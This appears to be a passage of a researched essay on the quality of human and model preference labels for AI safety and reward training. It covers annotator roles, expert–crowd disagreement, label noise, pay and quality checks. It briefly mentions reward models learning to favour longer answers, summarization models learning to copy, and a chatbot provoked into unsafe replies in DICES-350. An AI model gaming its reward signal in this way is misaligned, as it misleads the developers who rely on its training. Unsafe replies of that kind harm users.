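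| Evidence about a community's opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of the above | The share of people holding each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither of the above | Whatever is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project in the extension role, since its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who decided for themselves what "harmless" meant, fit the evidence role better. Their low agreement with Anthropic's researchers is therefore a weaker sign of poor work than the same rate would be at OpenAI.

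Mixing annotators' roles can also undermine a project. If a developer recruits annotators to represent the public and then dismisses those who disagree with staff, the remaining group represents the staff. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If a developer tells annotators only to check that answers are "harmless", some will give their own view and others will guess the company's. Coyne suggests this partly explains low agreement in feedback data, though nobody seems to have tested it.

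### Policy experts and a diverse crowd

The conversation about Asian people comes from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared experts' and crowdworkers' labels for the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. The experts were the kind of people who write safety guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. The 104 crowdworkers, all in the United States, varied in age and ethnicity, and each labelled every conversation. The researchers had excluded another 19 whose work looked careless.

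| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations, and the experts were stricter in most of those cases. The experts called half the conversations unsafe and the crowd's majority called 24% unsafe, so they had to disagree on at least 26%. Only the other 8 points come from the groups picking out different conversations, so most of the disagreement probably reflects different thresholds for calling a conversation unsafe.

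Majority voting widened the gap because a reply that a third of crowdworkers consider unsafe counts as safe. Individual crowdworkers answered "unsafe" 33% of the time.

Crowdworkers seem to have lacked information on some questions. They and the experts cited breaches of institutional policy about equally often, but for different conversations. Chance-corrected agreement between the groups was 0.13 on these breaches, compared with 0.31 on harmful content and 0.40 on political affiliation. In one conversation, a user cheerfully described setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joined in. The experts labelled it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Crowdworkers would not infer that rule from common sense, so a developer who wants them to apply it has to teach it.

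Other cases depended on knowledge that some crowdworkers may have lacked. When a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", the chatbot answered "Great!" and promised to be there when the user returned. The experts called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black crowdworkers, 70% of Latino ones, 59% of Asian ones and 44% of White ones. This is one striking example, and across all the conversations White crowdworkers agreed with the experts only slightly less than other groups did, a difference that could be due to chance.

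Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in expertise, with experts knowing the policy and crowdworkers knowing how people in their own communities react to remarks. The data are not enough to fully test this, because each conversation has only one expert label, so it is unknown how much the experts agree with each other.

Some disagreements are errors whatever the annotator's role. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the same conversations. For each annotator, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted their labels, then compared it with a list fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had marked replies unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing,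 or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to a misunderstanding and the other two to gaps in the policy, which did not specify whether a deflection was good enough. But they looked for extra reasons to call a reply unsafe, so they could find only annotators who were stricter than the experts. Their comparison therefore explains little of the main difference, which is that the crowd was more lenient than the experts.

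### Rewriting the criterion

Clearer rules can remove some disagreement even when the annotators stay the same. In the BeaverTails project, annotators at first judged whether a question and its answer were harmful and ranked the answers, all in a single step. They often disagreed with the researchers about whether an incorrect answer was harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Ji and colleagues concluded that their criterion was too simple, so they replaced it with 14 separate judgements about types of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm, and moved the ranking to a second step. Agreement between annotators and researchers in quality checks rose by about 15%.

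The researchers do not mention replacing anyone, so the same team of about 70 probably worked under both sets of instructions. All had passed a test that required 90% accuracy against the researchers' answers. But agreement on the actual work was only 60% to 70% at first, which suggests the test had not covered the cases annotators would disagree about.

Agreement rose by about 25 points over two months, to between 88% and 92%. The 15% increase attributed to the new criterion makes up about 10 of those points if it is a relative increase, or 15 if it means percentage points. Practice and almost daily discussions between the researchers and the annotation company may explain the rest. They may also explain part of the 15%, because no group kept the old instructions for comparison.

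The new guidelines contained conventions that few people would guess. For example, an answer that describes the events of January 6th as a Ukrainian election counts as safe, because factual errors matter only when they concern law, morality or personal safety. Calling that answer harmful would be defensible, but it would be wrong in the extension role. The rise in agreement means that annotators had learned to reproduce the researchers' judgement, but it is no evidence that the labels had moved closer to what the public considers harmful.

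Even with the detailed rules, annotators also often disagreed on rankings. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, two annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.63 and 0.22, respectively.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

If neither training nor clearer rules settle a question, a developer can at least try to remove annotators who have no stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many feedback labels do not reflect a real preference. They analysed two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In the other, described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people used their own values to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100.

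Some inconsistencies are hard to explain by an annotator's point of view. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

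To study the effect on harm labels, however, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = (variance of ratings within a theme) / (variance expected in a random set of the annotator's ratings).

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings of requests about self-harm vary about as much as their ratings of randomly chosen requests. In the paper's main result, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

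The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation in which panels of five annotators decided by majority whether a request scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label to 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half did so for 11 requests. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts.

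Even 11% may be high for ordinary safety data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, whose labels are the most likely to flip when ratings shift slightly. They aimed to take 64% of their requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

### Noise or a viewpoint

More consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make the combined labels too permissive. But the measure could produce part of this correlation.

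Suppose two annotators rate the same 15 requests, ten about self-harm and five small talk that belongs to no theme. The strict annotator gives 100 to all ten self-harm requests and 0 to the small talk. The lenient annotator gives 100 to the five worst self-harm requests and 0 to everything else. Both follow a clear rule and would give the same ratings the next day. Yet the strict annotator's ratio is 0, while the lenient annotator's is about 1.2, which counts as worse than random. Filtering by this ratio would remove the lenient annotator for having a different threshold.

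Carelessness could also produce the correlation. Random ratings on this scale average about 50, so careless annotators would look lenient if careful ones averaged well above that. Ratings of clearly harmless requests would help distinguish carelessness from leniency. A lenient annotator would rate a question about the weather near 0, while a careless one would sometimes rate it as dangerous.

Repeated items are a better basis for filtering annotators, because a person with an unusual but stable view can pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so nobody yet knows how many of its harm labels would flip under such a filter.

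Annotators' age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were, which is some reassurance that the filter would not exclude a particular demographic group. But the same kinds of traits, on their own, explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so a filter could remove a viewpoint without changing the panel's demographic mix.

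### A written policy or a representative public

Supporters of trained annotators and a written policy can cite the fireworks case. A company must follow laws most people do not know, and it may change its rules faster than public attitudes change. Coyne adds that the extension role leaves responsibility with the developer. If a company claims to follow the public but keeps only annotators who agree with the company, it shifts some of the blame while keeping control.

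Annotators without a policy may also judge things the developer did not mean to ask about. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from annotators who rated AI-generated images for harm. Some annotators cited distorted faces or a mismatch between the image and the prompt. The researchers see these as concerns that the official categories leave out, but a developer could reasonably call them complaints about quality. A third of the annotators left no comments, so the comments may not be typical of the group's reasoning.

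One argument for involving the public is that a few policy writers cannot anticipate every harm. The 2023 comparison of experts and crowdworkers cites an earlier study of images on Twitter, in which community members recognised signs of gang activity that specially trained social work students had missed. Another argument is that public input makes decisions more legitimate. Coyne argues that when reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss a political controversy, developers should seek binding input from the community instead of imposing their own view.

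Annotators trained in the same written policy can still disagree about whether an image is safe. For the dataset described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 images that five policy-trained annotators had already labelled. They gave priority to images on which the earlier labels were evenly split.

The 637 annotators' ratings differed only slightly by demographic group. When they rated how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black annotator would give a higher score than a White one was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. Most of the disagreement was therefore within groups, so balancing a panel by demographics captures only part of it.

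Rastogi and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and DICES-350 used a similar design with 12 groups. Such panels are diverse, which helps to uncover harms that only some people notice, but they are not representative, because small groups count as much as large ones. A representative panel, however, can outvote the people who best recognise a harm. If four-fifths of the DICES crowdworkers had been White, with the rest divided equally among the other three groups, just under half would have called the "lynching tree" reply unsafe.

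Coyne proposes splitting the task and choosing a role for each part. Annotators trained in the developer's preferences would judge tone, people with medical knowledge would check doses, a community sample would judge offensiveness, and a representative panel would decide how to handle political controversies. This requires several sets of labels instead of one. Someone must also decide how much each set counts when they conflict, and that decision could belong to the designers, experts or the public.

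## What weaker labels cost the trained model

When one of two answers really is better, a developer can make up for inaccurate labels by buying more of them. Whether that costs less than hiring better annotators depends on what each group is paid and the kind of mistakes they make. Extra labels average out random mistakes but not the mistakes annotators share, which the model then learns.

### How many weaker labels replace a better one

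Suppose a developer wants to know how much people value cited sources. Each comparison pairs an answer that has sources with one that has none. A label counts as +1 if the annotator picks the answer with sources and −1 otherwise. With perfect labels, the average would be some number s. If annotators are right with probability p and make mistakes at random, the average becomes

p × s + (1 − p) × (−s) = (2p − 1) × s.

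If each label is correct with probability p, mistakes multiply the average signal s by 2p − 1, which weakens it without changing its direction. Dividing the average by 2p − 1 restores s but also magnifies the chance variation. That variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed for the same precision grows roughly as 1 / (2p − 1)².

At 85% accuracy, 2p − 1 is 0.7 and its square is 0.49; at 75%, they are 0.5 and 0.25. One label at 85% is therefore worth about two at 75%. If nearly everyone prefers sources, it is worth up to 2.9, because accurate labels then vary less. The factor 2p − 1 also appears in robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2ε, which equals 2p − 1 because ε is the error rate. When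 half the labels are wrong, the divisor is zero and more data does not help.

A majority vote is another way to combine cheap labels. Three annotators at 75% reach

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

almost the accuracy of the better annotator. For training, though, it is usually better to spread the three labels over three comparisons. Together they then carry 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 units of information, while one majority label at 84% carries 0.47. OpenAI's majority of three in 2020 brought labels closer to the researchers' choices, but at three times the price. Voting makes more sense for test sets, where each label has to be right.

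### What annotators earn

CBS News reports that Mercor pays generalists $50 an hour and psychiatry experts up to $350, with an average of $105 across its AI training jobs. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) also puts the median advertised rate at $50, based on 3,262 rates on 49 platforms in early December. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives lower figures, with the average AI trainer earning $31 an hour, simple tasks paying $12 to $25, and licensed professionals getting $75 to $200.

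If specialists and generalists take equally long over a comparison, the formula gives the accuracy below which generalists are the worse buy:

| Specialist's pay, compared with a generalist's | Specialist is 85% accurate | Specialist is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 75% | 82% |
| 5 times | 66% | 70% |
| 7 times | 63% | 67% |

Mercor's average rate is about twice its generalist rate, so hiring a specialist who is right 85% of the time instead of a generalist who is right 75% of the time roughly breaks even. A psychiatrist on $350 an hour who is right 95% of the time is worth the money only where generalists would be right less than 67% of the time. Generalists may well fall below that level on answers about medication, but probably not on answers about holiday plans.

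These sums include only wages, and a buyer also pays the vendor's margin and the cost of review. Wages are a poor guide to skill. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the ratio reaches 12.5 ($300 against $24). Actual earnings can fall below the advertised rate. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an annotator describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

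Such a time limit, if it halves the time per comparison, doubles the number of labels for the same wages. By the formula, this is worthwhile as long as accuracy, starting at 85%, doesn't fall below about 75%. But the formula assumes random mistakes, and people in a hurry tend to rely on shortcuts, so their mistakes may not be random.

### Mistakes that more labels cannot remove

Suppose one group of annotators is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Another group always picks the longer answer, which is right 85% of the time. With enough labels, a reward model can learn the right preference from the first group. But it learns to reward length from the second group's labels, and adding more reinforces this, even though they are worth twice as much by the formula. OpenAI's 2019 summarization models learned to copy in much the same way.

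Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and systematic label errors in a simulation. They gave each feature of an answer a true weight, reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels, and compared the weights a model learned with the true ones. With correct labels, the learned weights pointed about 9 degrees away from the true direction. Random reversals increased the error to 22 degrees, and reversals that depended on a feature unrelated to quality increased it to 34 degrees. The correction that divides by 1 − 2ε left both angles unchanged because it adjusts how strong the preferences are, not which features they depend on.

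This kind of error affects language models too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tied the probability of a reversed label to features such as answer length, and the accuracy of standard training methods dropped sharply as reversals became more common. A method that learned how the reversals depended on those features lost much less accuracy, but it can help only if someone has included the right features.

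### Training on reversed labels

The harm from random errors is better documented. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model on summaries and chatbot replies. They took the correct preferences from a much larger reward model, reversed some of them, and measured how often the trained model beat the model it had started from.

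When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula predicts this pattern, since going from 10% to 20% wrong multiplies the number of labels required by 1.8, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

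If contract annotators are wrong 25% of the time and staff 15%, both error rates are on the flatter part of the curve. Replacing one group with the other should change the win rate by less than 10 points, provided the errors are random. Gao and colleagues found that three types of error did about equal harm when they occurred at the same rate, but none of the three involved annotators sharing a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

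Their paper also puts the error rate of crowdworkers on one chatbot benchmark at 19% to 37%, counting every mismatch with the reference as the crowdworker's mistake. If the reference is wrong just as often, and its errors are independent of the crowdworkers', the same mismatches imply error rates of 11% to 25%. That is closer to the usual range of 5% to 20% given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

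Luo and colleagues ran a newer test with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They reversed up to 30% of 19,852 labels at random and compared each trained model with one trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. Besides standard training, they tested robust DPO and two methods that adjust labels individually. Their own method, RW-DPO, gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with a partly trained model's predictions. The other, from *PLC-DPO* (2026), estimates the probability that each label is reversed or that the two responses are tied.

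| Labels reversed | Standard DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods seem to eliminate the harm from random errors. They may not do this by finding the wrong labels, since both also beat standard training when the researchers had reversed no labels. Luo and colleagues measured the finished model and found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. *PLC-DPO* reports better detection during training. With 20% of labels reversed, the estimated chance of a reversal averaged 0.47 for the reversed labels and 0.20 for the rest. The results may differ because the model had come to fit the wrong labels by the end of training.

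Neither result shows that a developer can ignore annotator quality. This language-model test used random label reversals. If most annotators shared a shortcut, the partly trained model would learn it too, and these methods would then treat the few annotators who chose correctly as unreliable.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Because hard comparisons have the most errors, Gao and colleagues tried dropping them. They kept only pairs where the reward model that defined the right answers gave one answer at least an 80% chance of winning. This removed more than half the data, but the trained model still improved whenever the errors had been concentrated on close pairs. Filtering did not help when errors were purely random, because the share of wrong labels was the same among the remaining pairs. A 99% threshold made the model worse. These results overstate what a developer could achieve, because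 no developer has a reward model that defines the right answers. OpenAI's attempt to filter by annotator in 2020 had not helped.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* seems to recommend the opposite. It compares four reward models, each trained on a different set of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 data. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, one had a deliberate mix, and one was random. The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set the least accurate.

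The sets also produced reward models with different strengths, measured by the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of news summaries. The model trained on the mixed set did better on coherence (0.54, compared with 0.35 for the high-agreement set) and on choosing relevant content (0.74 against 0.51). The model trained on the high-agreement set did much better on factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35). Pairs that everyone agrees on often contain an obvious flaw, so a model trained only on them may learn to spot little beyond such flaws.

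Closer pairs can be more useful for training because, under the Bradley-Terry model, their labels give more information about the gap between the two answers' scores. If P is the probability that an annotator picks the first answer, that information is P(1 − P). It is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4, where the annotator's choice is almost certain in advance. But pairs that split annotators evenly may differ in little that matters, so even a precise estimate of the gap may reveal little about what makes an answer good.

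The two studies are therefore compatible. Both suggest that comparisons with close to 50/50 preferences make poor training data, and that keeping only the most obvious comparisons isn't best either. In the agreement study, the high-agreement set clearly beat the low-agreement set and did worse only than the more varied sets. Gao and colleagues blamed the failure of their 99% threshold on the loss of data, but the four sets in the agreement study were the same size, so the kind of comparison must matter too. An 80% threshold still keeps many moderately difficult pairs. The mixed set's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tested the reward models on a random sample of comparisons, which also had mixed agreement.

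Finding the wrong labels among hard comparisons takes more than one label each. Luo and colleagues proved that even someone who knew the exact gap between two answers' scores would misjudge whether a single label had been reversed with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + e^|gap|),

if reversed and faithful labels were equally common. The probability is 5% at a gap of 3, 27% at a gap of 1 and 50% when the answers are equally good. A second opinion on a hard comparison can therefore be worth buying even though spreading labels out is usually more efficient.

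### Careful checking of a small share

A cheaper option is to have people check a small share of the labels thoroughly and let models handle the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the company Skywork AI did this with 40 million comparisons from public datasets. Annotators first verified a small set under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled other comparisons, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the results, found where it still made mistakes, and collected more comparisons like those. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, software filtered the remainder without human help. The final dataset had 26 million comparisons.

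In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 checked ones were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

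How people did the checking mattered even more. The same annotators worked under three sets of conditions:

| What the annotators had | Average score of the resulting reward model |
|---|---|
| (Starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that comparison | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

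The same annotators worked in every condition, so selection cannot explain the gain. It came from written guidance and tools, which a vendor can give a new contract annotator on the first day. The annotators labelled a different subset of comparisons in each condition, and this alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided reading may therefore not be real, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much larger than the difference in subsets could explain.

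Skywork's discarded labels were also useful. The team took comparisons that had failed the checks, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added them to the training data. The largest model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. When labels are wrong more than half the time, 2p − 1 is negative, and reversing them makes most of them correct. Random carelessness can't lower accuracy below 50%, so many of the original mistakes must have been systematic.

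### Test items, repeats and bonuses

Hidden test items cost much less than expert review, but they have to be well chosen. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a test item needs an answer that is certain and should look like the rest of the queue. They suggest letting a reward model pick the comparisons it is most sure about and having experts review the selection. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

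They tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Some test items were realistic comparisons, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared people who passed every test item with people who failed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining comparisons when the test items were realistic, so realistic items were better at separating careful annotators from careless ones.

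Items chosen this way tend to be easy, so an annotator who relies on a shortcut may get all of them right. A vendor should therefore add items where likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking annotators by showing them some comparisons twice. If a careful annotator repeats a choice 95% of the time and a less careful one guesses on a fifth of the items, the less careful one will repeat only 86% of choices. About 65 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart, with a 10% chance of mistaking either one for the other. Checking against an expert takes far more items when the comparisons are close. If 75% of people, experts included, would prefer the same answer, the expert will agree with the careful annotator 62.5% of the time and with the less careful one 60% of the time, so telling them apart would take about 2,500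 items. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal checker would need 100 to 500 items on three real datasets.

The advantage of repeating items depends on careful annotators being consistent. In the experiment where people judged chatbot answers twice, they made the same choice only 68% of the time. If that is normal, a vendor would need about 1,100 repeats to identify an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items. No number of repeats will identify someone who always picks the longer answer, because that person's choices are consistent.

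Test results can also determine pay. Liu and colleagues model a company that cannot see how hard an annotator works and an annotator who would rather work less. A common scheme pays a fixed bonus to everyone above a pass mark. Annotators who know the test is accurate have no reason to do much better than the mark, so adding test items helps less than standard statistics would predict. The company's loss from not seeing the effort shrinks as 1 / √(n log n) under a fixed bonus, where n is the number of test items, and as 1 / n under a bonus that rises steadily with the score. If those rates hold for small numbers of test items, going from 25 to 100 cuts the loss to 42% of what it was with the fixed bonus and to 25% with the rising one.

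The case for bonuses is still mostly theoretical. The Prolific experiment compared two kinds of test item, so it does not show how much a bonus improves the labels. A bonus also rewards whatever the test measures, so if the test items are biased, annotators will earn more by learning the bias.

### Models as annotators

AI models are now an alternative to contract annotators. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 score chatbot replies on six kinds of behaviour, such as asking a clarifying question or leaving an important decision to the user. They also had 468 crowdworkers score 900 of the replies, with about five scores for each. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.583 between o3 and the average crowdworker score, but only 0.320 between one crowdworker and the average of the others.

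So a developer who wanted to predict the crowd's average would have done better with o3 than with one crowdworker. This is a weak test, because one person's score is noisy and a developer could average several. The comparison also slightly favored o3, because its target was the average of all five scores, which is less noisy than an average of four.

Higher agreement with the crowd does not make o3 right, since crowdworkers, as Sturgeon and colleagues caution, are not a source of ground truth on these questions. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended to side with o3, but they had also written the scoring rules and would often agree with a model that follows them closely. Following the rules closely is an advantage in the extension role, where annotators apply the designers' judgement, but it does not help a developer who wants to know what the public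 thinks.

Newer models have done better still on some tasks. In the 2026 study of legal answers, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order more often than practising lawyers did, though always choosing the longer answer would have beaten both. The labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons that GPT-4 labelled in 2023, look less reliable. *PLC-DPO* reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of its labels. If GPT-4 and the reward model were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 87% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably share some mistakes, so their true accuracy may be lower.

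Shared mistakes are the main drawback of model labels. Contract annotators have different habits, so some of their errors cancel out, but one model's habits affect all of its labels. Using several models helps only to the extent that they differ. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, four models agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.72 to 0.80, far above the crowdworkers' alpha. The models may have applied the rules more accurately than people did, or made the same mistakes as each other.

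Skywork's results suggest having people check some examples and language models use them to label more. Language models alone barely improved the reward model, but it scored 0.9 points higher when they could see similar human-checked examples. Those language models dated from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may need less help. Developers still need some human labels to find where a model's judgement differs from people's, and those labels are useful only if people made them. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques of AI. It now requires contractors to install time-tracking software.
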